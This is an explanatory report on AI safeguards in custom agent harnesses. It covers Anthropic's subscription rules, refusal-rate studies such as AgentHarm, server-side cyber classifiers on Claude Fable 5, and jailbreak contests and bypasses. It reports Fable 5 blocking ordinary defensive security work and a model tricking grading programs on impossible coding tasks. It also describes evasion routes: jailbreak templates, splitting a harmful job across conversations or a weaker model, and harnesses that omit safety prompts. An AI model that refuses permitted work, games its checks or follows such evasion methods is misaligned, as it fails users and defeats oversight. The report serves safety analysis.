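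The scheme also covered two of Anthropic's own products. The Agent SDK is a kit for building programs around Claude Code's agent loop. The command "claude -p" gives Claude Code a single instruction and prints the result, which is useful in scripts. Subscribers had been using both within their normal limits, so the new credit looked like a cut to them. Browne estimated that users of some popular tools would get 25 times less for their money. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* notes that a person might send hundreds of prompts a day while an agent sends thousands of requests, and predicts that every provider will have to move away from unlimited plans.

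On 15 June Anthropic announced that the scheme had begun, then suspended it two hours later. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that the Agent SDK, "claude -p" and third-party apps still draw on subscribers' normal limits. The rule for third-party apps doesn't seem to cover every outside harness. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduced a notice from the harness Pi warning that Anthropic billed such use per token rather than counting it towards the plan's limits. Anthropic probably distinguishes between apps built on its Agent SDK and harnesses that contact its servers with their own code.

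Anthropic brought back monthly credits in October, but they now come on top of the normal limits, and customers spend them through the API. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, subscribers on the two Max plans get $100 or $200 a month. Teams get $20 or $100 for each member, up to $500 in total, and the cheapest paid individual plan gets nothing.

Anthropic's rules still reserve subscription logins for its own applications. Developers who build products on Claude should use API keys, and may not offer a Claude login in their own programs or send customers' requests through a subscription. Anthropic can enforce these rules without warning.

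### Why a server can't be sure which program is calling

A server can identify an account fairly reliably. The provider issued the login credential or API key, so it can look up who owns the account, whether the bill is paid and what the account may do. A thief can still use a stolen credential to pose as the owner, but the provider can cancel that credential once someone reports the theft.

Identifying the program is harder because the server only receives data over a network and can't look at the customer's computer to see which program sent it. The official program can include its name in a request, but any other program can in principle send the same name. A vendor could put a secret in the official program and test for it, but the program has to use the secret on a computer that the customer controls, where a sufficiently skilled customer can examine everything it does. Anthropic's leak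 also shows that a vendor can expose its program's contents by accident.

A protected chip in a phone or games console can provide stronger evidence of which software is running, as long as the owner can't tamper with the system. Programmers generally need much more freedom to change the software on their computers. They also run coding agents on rented servers and inside containers, where a suitable chip may not be available.

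A provider can instead look for unusual patterns in an account's requests, but these can only show that an outside harness is likely. Someone who uses the official program in an odd way may look like the user of another harness, as the mistaken bans in January may illustrate. Making the test strict enough to catch more outside harnesses will also punish more legitimate customers. Each new version of the official program can also change what normal use looks like.

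"claude -p" exists so that other programs can operate Claude Code. Even a perfect check that every request came from the official program would therefore not show whether a person had typed the instructions or a script had generated them.

### What client checks can and can't do

These weaknesses matter less for pricing than for security. A provider can lose money on a few determined individuals and still make most customers pay the intended price. Popular harnesses have names, websites and many users, so their developers can't easily ignore a new rule. After the January block, OpenCode launched a $200 monthly plan that reportedly gave access to the models through a business API. By July, Claw Code's developers told users to supply an API key, and the tool did not support Claude subscriptions.

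Keeping subscribers in the official program also helps a vendor collect telemetry, which is automatic reports about the program's use and faults. The leaked source included an analytics service, which the Rust rewrite lacked on 1 April. An outside harness still has to send Anthropic the conversation, but it doesn't have to report crashes or which permissions the user granted.

A client check can also help a provider decide when to warn, charge or suspend an account, but the provider can suspend an account regardless of the harness. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access after finding that OpenAI had used Claude to benchmark its own models and test safety responses, which Anthropic considered a breach of its terms. Anthropic could do this without proving which program OpenAI was using.

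But none of this stops a paying API customer from using a custom harness. Anthropic's rules direct developers who want to do so to the API, where customers are expected to bring their own program, so the servers have no official one to check for. Only Anthropic's usage policy and its server checks still apply. Requiring Claude Code wouldn't prevent misuse, since a person can type a harmful request into it. Using Claude Code doesn't guarantee that Anthropic's server checks apply, either. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that some developers run it with other companies' models to save money.

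The October credits even make this kind of use cheaper, because Anthropic pays for the tokens. Liu and Han measured a cost of 39 cents per hard bug fix for Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent. At that rate, a subscriber with $100 of monthly credit could make about 250 attempts in a harness that contains none of Anthropic's safeguards.

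## Whether trained refusals hold under a different harness

A minimal agent connected to Anthropic's API can use the same models as Claude Code. If training gave a model a tendency to decline requests for malware, it has that tendency in either program. Tests since 2024 show that models refuse many openly harmful requests in a bare agent loop, but less reliably than in conversation, and that a few sentences in the harness's instructions can greatly change the refusal rate.

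### Why refusals travel, and why they can weaken

A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, which a customer can't edit when the model is hosted. The refusal therefore remains when the customer switches from Claude Code to mini-SWE-agent.

A model's weights determine how it responds to a given text, but the harness supplies most of that text. A vendor's system prompt may include instructions on handling dangerous requests, which a custom harness lacks unless its author writes similar ones. mini-SWE-agent's instructions, for instance, mostly cover the format of commands and the order of work.

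Agents also break a job into small steps. A person in a chat might ask for a harmful program in one sentence, which makes the purpose plain. An agent instead lists files, reads a settings file and checks which machines are on a network, all of which system administrators do every day. By the fortieth step, the original request is a small part of a long history, and a harness that summarises old material may drop it. If another program divided up the work, the model may never have received the purpose.

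Most of that history consists of file names, error messages and program output, which look little like the conversations in which models usually learn to refuse. Developers can also train models inside agent harnesses, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that harnesses differ substantially and keep changing, so good behaviour in one may not carry over to another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents, such as robots, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

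### AgentHarm, the starting point

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is the first set of tests of how agents respond when users directly ask them to carry out harmful work in several steps. It has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Versions with less detail or with hints bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight tools, all of them imitations that return prepared text, so the tests send no real emails or payments.

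The harness is a bare agent loop. Its system prompt encourages the model to finish the job with the tools and not to ask the user questions.

In one task, the agent has to arrange to buy a forged passport. The grading program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and a second model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. An agent that completes some of these steps gets partial credit, and the average across tasks is the harm score. Another model checks all the agent's messages for refusals, because some agents refused only after several tool calls. Each task also has a harmless version (in this case, reporting a lost passport), which shows whether the agent can do that kind of work.

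GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks and had a harm score of 48.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%, while Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% and scored 82.2%. When GPT-4o didn't refuse, it did the harmful tasks about as well as the harmless ones.

The team also tried a jailbreak, which is wording designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. A single template, adapted from research on chatbots, cut the refusal rate to 16.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13.6% for GPT-4o, but Claude 3 Haiku refused slightly more often with it.

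To compare agents with chatbots, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some tasks so that the model could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the chat versions. For the three Claude models tested, refusal rates were about 7 percentage points higher in chat. All these percentages fit a sample of 44 tasks, although the paper describes 76. If the sample was 44, each Claude gap comes from only three tasks, while GPT-4o's comes from ten and is better evidence of a real difference.

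Providers have replaced all these models several times since 2024, so their refusal rates don't indicate how often current models refuse.

### Requests that models refuse in chat but act on with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared how five open-weight models behave in chat and with tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and more pressure to comply. The harness had no planning or memory. A program checked each tool call against 20 rules covering actions such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required authorisation.

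Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call for 52% of the requests it had refused. For the other four models, that figure was between 10% and 29%. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but this overstates its safety. It used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and the call was unsafe every time.

In this comparison, the versions with tools name particular tools, so the wording changes along with the model's abilities, and either could affect the result. Also, none of the five models is near the frontier.

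Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models, which represent text as lists of numbers. They subtracted the average list for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and found a pattern associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. Its strength also helped predict behaviour in all five. In a randomly chosen pair of one safe and one unsafe run, the pattern is weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time.

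When the team restored the refusal signal to its strength in chat, between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls stopped, depending on the model. In most of those cases the model made no tool call at all, so the change made it less active without making its choices safer. A weaker refusal signal therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but it is a small part for most of these models.

### Refusal rates in 2026

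Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share weights, has the most detailed recent results for agents. It describes a test with 61 malicious coding requests, such as writing malware or flooding a website with traffic, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Each model attempts every request ten times with Claude Code's standard tools and system prompt. Anthropic turns off the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so the results reflect only the weights and the prompt.

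A separate test gives the model control of a computer and asks it to carry out 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance and large-scale abuse. On its Transparency Hub in October, Anthropic (2026) published these refusal rates for both tests:

| Model | Malicious coding requests | Harmful computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
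| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |

Small differences here mean little, because Anthropic notes that updates to its tests can change the results for earlier models. In September, it had reported 90.3% and 85.7% for Mythos 5.1. The improvement from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 is far too large for such updates to explain.

Even so, Opus 5.5 failed to refuse nearly one in five attempts at requests Anthropic chose because they clearly break its rules. These rates can't be compared directly with AgentHarm's because the tasks differ. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) shows how much the choice of tasks and setup may matter. There, a Claude model working alone refused only 59% of 49 hazardous tasks, and a Qwen model refused 57%. A GPT model complied at least partly with 76%.

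Refusals seem to have been weaker when models operated a computer through its screen. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, as quoted by The Decoder, standard alignment training is "likely less effective in GUI settings" (graphical interfaces with windows and buttons). Most of the models in the table refuse somewhat less often in the computer test than in the coding test, but Claude Opus 5 refused more often, at 93.8% for computer tasks and 83.6% for coding.

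### How much the vendor's prompts contribute

Someone deciding how safe Claude is in a custom harness would want to compare its refusal rates on the same coding test with and without Claude Code's own instructions. The difference would show what the harness contributed. Readers can no longer make this comparison from the September card, because Anthropic now applies the Claude Code system prompt by default and reports only that result.

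The web page *Claude Code* summarises Anthropic's results from April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.7% of prohibited requests without a reminder connected with the file tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.9% with the reminder. Because the models are different, the gap doesn't measure the reminder's effect, but the results do show that a model can refuse nearly all of these requests without it. But Mythos Preview also helped with only 92.8% of permitted requests, compared with 97.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

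Other tests do compare the same model with and without added instructions:

| Model and measure | Without | With | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: AgentHarm refusals | 48.9% | 82.6% | +33.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: AgentHarm refusals | 85.2% | 95.1% | +9.9 |
| Mistral Large 2: AgentHarm refusals | 1.1% | 32.7% | +31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B: unsafe calls after refusing in chat | 37% | 11% | −26 |
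| Mistral-7B: unsafe calls after refusing in chat | 25% | 23% | −2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview: cheating on impossible coding tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% | −17.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1: appropriate replies about self-harm | 60% | 94% | +34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1: appropriate replies about elections | 90% | 88% | −2 |

AgentHarm added a two-sentence instruction to refuse malicious or illegal requests. Gupta and colleagues used a system prompt with explicit safety reminders. The cheating test used a harness with tools like Claude Code's and measured how often the model tricked the grading program after being instructed not to.

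Only the two Fable 5.1 rows measure a vendor's real product prompt, and they come from long Claude.ai conversations that involved no coding. Anthropic had added specific guidance about self-harm to that prompt shortly before launch. The self-harm scores have margins of error of 14 points without the prompt and 7 with it, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. On elections, where the model already did well, the prompt made no detectable difference.

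The effect of a vendor's prompt therefore depends heavily on the model and the subject. A current Claude model in a bare loop may well refuse a smaller share of malicious coding requests than the 81% to 89% in Anthropic's October results, but no published figure shows how much smaller. A developer who wants stronger refusals can add a safety instruction to a custom harness in a few minutes, but a hostile customer will leave it out, so a provider can't rely on the prompt to prevent misuse.

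### One refusal rate over a long task

These percentages describe single requests or short tasks, but an agent may need dozens of model replies to finish a job. Suppose a harmful job takes 20 requests and the model has a 5% chance of refusing each one, a low rate because most of the steps look ordinary. If the refusals are independent and a single refusal ends the job, the chance of finishing is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That chance falls to about 8% for 50 requests and to less than 1% for 100.

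On this calculation, even a weak tendency to refuse would stop almost every long attack. But the calculation assumes that refusals at different steps are independent. A model that refuses 5% of requests in 20-step jobs might refuse every step in 5% of runs and none in the rest, in which case 95% of the jobs succeed. If every run instead contains exactly one refusal, at a step that varies between runs, no job succeeds. The average refusal rate alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

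Refusals probably cluster. When a model has already agreed to ten steps, it receives the next request along with a record of that cooperation, which may make it more likely to continue. The history can also make a refusal more likely if a later step makes the purpose obvious. Some requests are also easier to recognise as harmful than others. Anthropic's 90.3% for Mythos 5.1 could mean that the model refused every request about nine times in ten, or that it always refused 55 of the 61 and almost never refused the other six. In the first case, a user who kept retrying a refused request would eventually succeed, while in the second, retrying would make little difference.

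In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, successful attacks were strongly clustered in a few scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning turned on, and about 0.3% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 18 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only seven did. Resisting a hidden instruction differs from refusing a user, but the result shows that estimates made by multiplying an average success rate across attempts can be very misleading.

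A single refusal may not end the task either, because the user can try again. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the jailbreak template five times on each AgentHarm task, with some randomness in its replies. Its harm score averaged 65.1% across all attempts and 79.7% when only the best attempt on each task was counted. But repeated attempts also give a provider more evidence of what the user is trying to do.

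### What refusals stop, and what the model can't know

Refusals cost little to operate. The provider pays for the training once, and the model then declines within the answer it would have generated anyway, so no extra system has to run. Refusals work in any harness against anyone who asks plainly, including a novice who would give up after the first one.

Trained refusals can block legitimate customers' requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the permitted ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model helped with permitted security work more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often. Better training can make a model both more helpful with permitted requests and more likely to refuse malicious ones.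 Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of the permitted requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, and refused far more of the malicious ones.

Training can't give the model facts missing from its prompt. A security tester with a signed contract may ask for the same network scan as an intruder, and the model can't check the contract. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. A stricter model would refuse more of the honest testers and still couldn't tell which claims were true.

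In a custom harness, the customer controls most of the prompt, so a model can assess a request correctly from the text it has and still help with something harmful. If someone splits a job across 20 separate conversations, the model decides whether to refuse in each one with about a twentieth of the evidence. The provider can examine all 20 together if they came through the same account.

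## Claude Fable 5: safeguards that run on the provider's servers

A trained refusal relies on the same model that a hostile user is trying to persuade, but a provider can add separate checks on its own servers. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, when it released one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Approved users got Claude Mythos 5, with fewer of those classifiers. Both have the same weights, so any difference in what users can do comes from the safeguards.

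### What the safeguards withhold

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it started in April for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic tested whether the model could turn crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. The test covered 50 types of crash, and Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic offered the public before Fable 5, succeeded in 8.8%. The test left out some of Firefox's normal defences, so the results don't measure how easily either model could attack a real browser.

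Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards off. When it turned on Fable 5's classifiers for ExploitBench, another test of exploit writing, they flagged 407 of 410 runs. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 offers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8. That conclusion covers people who ask openly, because Anthropic did not try to evade the classifiers in its launch tests of cyber tasks.

### From the probe to the older model

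Fable 5 converts the text of a request into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them until it can produce an answer. A probe is a small program trained to recognise particular patterns in those numbers. Anthropic uses a probe to screen all of Fable 5's traffic for suspicious cyber activity.

If the probe flags an exchange, the servers pass it to the classifier, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful cyber work. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Two stages presumably save money, because the probe reuses numbers the model has already calculated and the more expensive classifier handles only what the probe flags.

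On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a blocked request then goes to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice of the switch. A security question therefore often gets an answer, but from a model that is much worse at writing exploits. Opus 4.8 also has its own, weaker cyber safeguards.

Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, then added attacks written by automated red-teamers, which are programs that act as hostile users. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because it considers them the most likely route to widespread abuse. Blocks in these tasks can come late. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged a run after 27 turns on average, by which time an agent has usually read files and run commands.

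*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, says flagged prompts never reach the model. That can't be quite right for cyber requests, because the activations don't exist until the model starts processing the text.

Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

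### The same check behind any harness

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent send their requests to the same servers, which run the same weights, and the probe works on the resulting activations. Someone who writes a harness can leave out the approval step, the sandbox and the vendor's system prompt, but cannot request Fable 5 without the probe. The harness also has to resend the conversation at every step, so the provider's checks receive the results of earlier commands along with the latest request.

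The harness still supplies most of the text that the classifier judges. Anthropic counts custom harnesses, specially worded prompts and multi-agent systems as possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

A block also looks different from one harness to another. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, while the API returned a refusal unless the developer had turned on the fallback. A minimal agent might stop when it received that refusal. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so people running benchmarks who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

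### Four categories of cyber use

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and these testers may send the same requests as criminals. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests into four categories by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Malware, sabotage of power or water systems, sending stolen data to an attacker | Block all of it |
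| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, attacks on passwords | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow it; any block is probably a mistake |

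The line between prohibited and benign work is not always clear. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as avoiding detection by antivirus software, but it bans them because attackers gain much more from them. Although incident response is on the benign list, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators with that work in July.

Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) that many other models can find, because defenders can then fix them, but it tried to block the model from finding complex ones that normally only top experts would notice. A classifier has to distinguish between the two before anyone knows how hard the flaw is to find, and the correct decision also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

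These classifiers do not cover fraud that involves no malware, cheating in games or theft from cryptocurrency wallets, though other classifiers cover some of this misuse.

### The safety margin

No classifier separates the categories perfectly, so Anthropic has to choose which mistakes it would rather make. Suppose, for example, that a provider receives 10,000 requests about security in a day, 100 of them from attackers, and a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100.

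| Provider blocks scores above | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 |
| 50 | 2 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 |

Lowering the threshold stops 18 more attacks but also blocks 891 more harmless requests, or about 50 for each extra attack stopped. Attacks make up 80 of the 179 requests blocked at the higher threshold but only 98 of the 1,088 blocked at the lower one, where more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless.

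The safety margin is the range of scores, here 50 to 80, in which the provider blocks requests even though they are probably harmless. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If an attacker rewords a request so that its score drops from 90 to 60, a threshold of 80 would let it through, but a threshold of 50 would still block it. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

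### How long the safeguards held

Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to stop everyone. It wants any jailbreak to take enough time and resources that it can respond before criminals use it widely. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all cyber tasks at once, and less about those that work for a single task.

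In its launch announcement, Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty that found no universal jailbreak. Nearly all of that effort went into a public contest on a different model, Opus 4.8, behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The contest drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

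Participants in both contests worked inside a Claude Code harness, where they could write the system prompt and add tools. They had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both restrictions as limits on its confidence. They matter a good deal here because a programmer with an API key and a custom harness has neither.

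Anthropic's automated attacker did have these freedoms, with up to 400 turns for each task. It completed 5% of a set of short, mostly simple hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7 under their usual safeguards.

Human specialists made some progress against these safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, used a custom harness and many attempts to exploit a Firefox flaw with Opus 4.8, which was running behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. It had developed the approach against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it. AISI tested Fable 5's final safeguards and had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get an agent to take several harmful steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI was still working on the attack at launch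 and warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single requests, and none got Fable 5 to comply. So someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet will probably fail, but a specialist team may partly succeed given a week.

### The June suspension

The first serious dispute over the safeguards came three days after launch. On 12 June, the US government used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended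 both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig considered the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that the administration cited national security concerns about a potential jailbreak, and that Anthropic called the suspension a misunderstanding.

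Anthropic gave its own assessment at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocks as a safety margin, and had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

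If those comparisons are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. The comparisons are good evidence about the flaws in the report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made possible, and they come from the company whose product was at stake. The government didn't have them on 12 June. It knew that someone had got past the safeguards of a model related to one that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and it had to decide before anyone had finished checking how serious the bypass was.

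The two sides settled the matter with a new classifier that Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

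The new classifier raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The suspension had stopped Claude Code and every custom harness at once, and the new classifier applied to all of them without anyone installing an update.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the problem in June was that there was no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

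An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
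- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find gets none.

The sum gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for instance if Anthropic has no quick fix or if the technique becomes worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

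Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same behaviour today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner can detect the flaw. By that reasoning, the June bypass would probably also have rated at or near zero.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools keeps a provider from treating every leak as an emergency. But the jailbreak's severity rating also falls when other companies release more dangerous models, even though the world is no safer. A government might reasonably care about the total danger as well as one model's contribution to it. The rating also depends on who decides which tools count as widely available, and companies that build or sell these models wrote the first draft of the scale.

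Anthropic has promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. It also monitors outside reports through a programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers submit security flaws.

### Complaints from defenders

For many security researchers, the immediate problem was that Fable 5 wouldn't do their ordinary work. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related," with reading a blog post as her example. Matt Suiche, also a security specialist, said that even asking the model to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

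A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK found that requests containing terms central to defensive work, including CVEs (the catalogue numbers of known vulnerabilities), often went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of all sessions, which the practitioner mistook for a false-positive rate of about 5%. If 3% of sessions concerned security, the classifiers could block every one of them and the total could still be under 5%.

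Anthropic had conceded at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It argued that a cautious setting let it release the model's other abilities sooner, and promised to narrow the classifiers over time. It recommended Opus 4.8 for legitimate hacking work, through a programme that verifies customers' identities.

This answer suits occasional users better than professionals. Someone who asks one security question a month loses little when Opus 4.8 answers it. Professional defenders may need the stronger model to find flaws before attackers do, but in June only Glasswing partners could get it.

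The safeguards can also affect people who aren't doing security work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July. An outside benchmark found that the weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic loosened some rules when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It lets users at every access level use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable form of a program. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they rarely have a target's source code. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5.

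The safeguards still lower the model's performance on some tasks. Anthropic put both versions of the model in one benchmark table for the first time, and paddo notes a 5.1-point gap between them on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, although paddo says the tasks don't involve hacking.

Blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic has released newer Opus models. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 52.4% of attempts, about six times the rate for Opus 4.8. That may be why Anthropic kept the older model, since using Opus 5 as the fallback would give blocked users much of what the classifiers are supposed to withhold.

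Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions it produced an exploit by combining permitted help from Fable 5.1 with critical steps from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, which would make its contribution unimportant, but this is a prediction rather than a measured result.

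These sessions show that a check on the provider's servers can't take account of work that happens in another company's model. Fable 5.1 never received the target or the overall aim in these sessions. When testers did state the aim, the safeguards blocked them. Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic for its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

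Outside testing decreased with this release. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic left AISI out of pre-launch testing for the first time. AISI had made some of the fastest progress against Fable 5's safeguards in June, so its absence removes a useful comparison. Anthropic reports no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5 or 5.1.

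Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. They are again a single model, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on their system card, confirms that only the safeguards differ. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Penetration testing and exploit writing remain blocked. Opus 4.8 still takes over for cybersecurity, and Opus 5 now takes over for biology.

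Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. Fewer blocks could mean that the classifiers have become better at recognising harmless work or that Anthropic has accepted a smaller safety margin, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic took these figures from its own products, Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork. People who connect a custom harness to the API may be blocked at a different rate, particularly if they do more security work than the average user.

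Defenders now have more ways to reach the unrestricted model. Anthropic invites organisations to apply for Mythos through expanded verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities. In that product, Anthropic provides the harness and chooses the task.

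## OpenAI's cyber access rules: safeguards tied to accounts and identity

OpenAI has tied much of its protection against the use of its models for hacking to accounts, because a customer with a custom harness still needs one. A classifier that judges only the conversation may be unable to tell a penetration tester from a criminal, but a provider can also consider who holds the account and what else the account has sent recently. OpenAI relaxes some safeguards for customers who verify their identity, and it temporarily cuts off accounts that send too much suspicious traffic.

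Records of past requests can also expose a harmful task that someone has split across many conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives other examples of misuse they can reveal, such as repeated attempts to find a gap in the safeguards and several accounts working together.

### From identity checks to Daybreak

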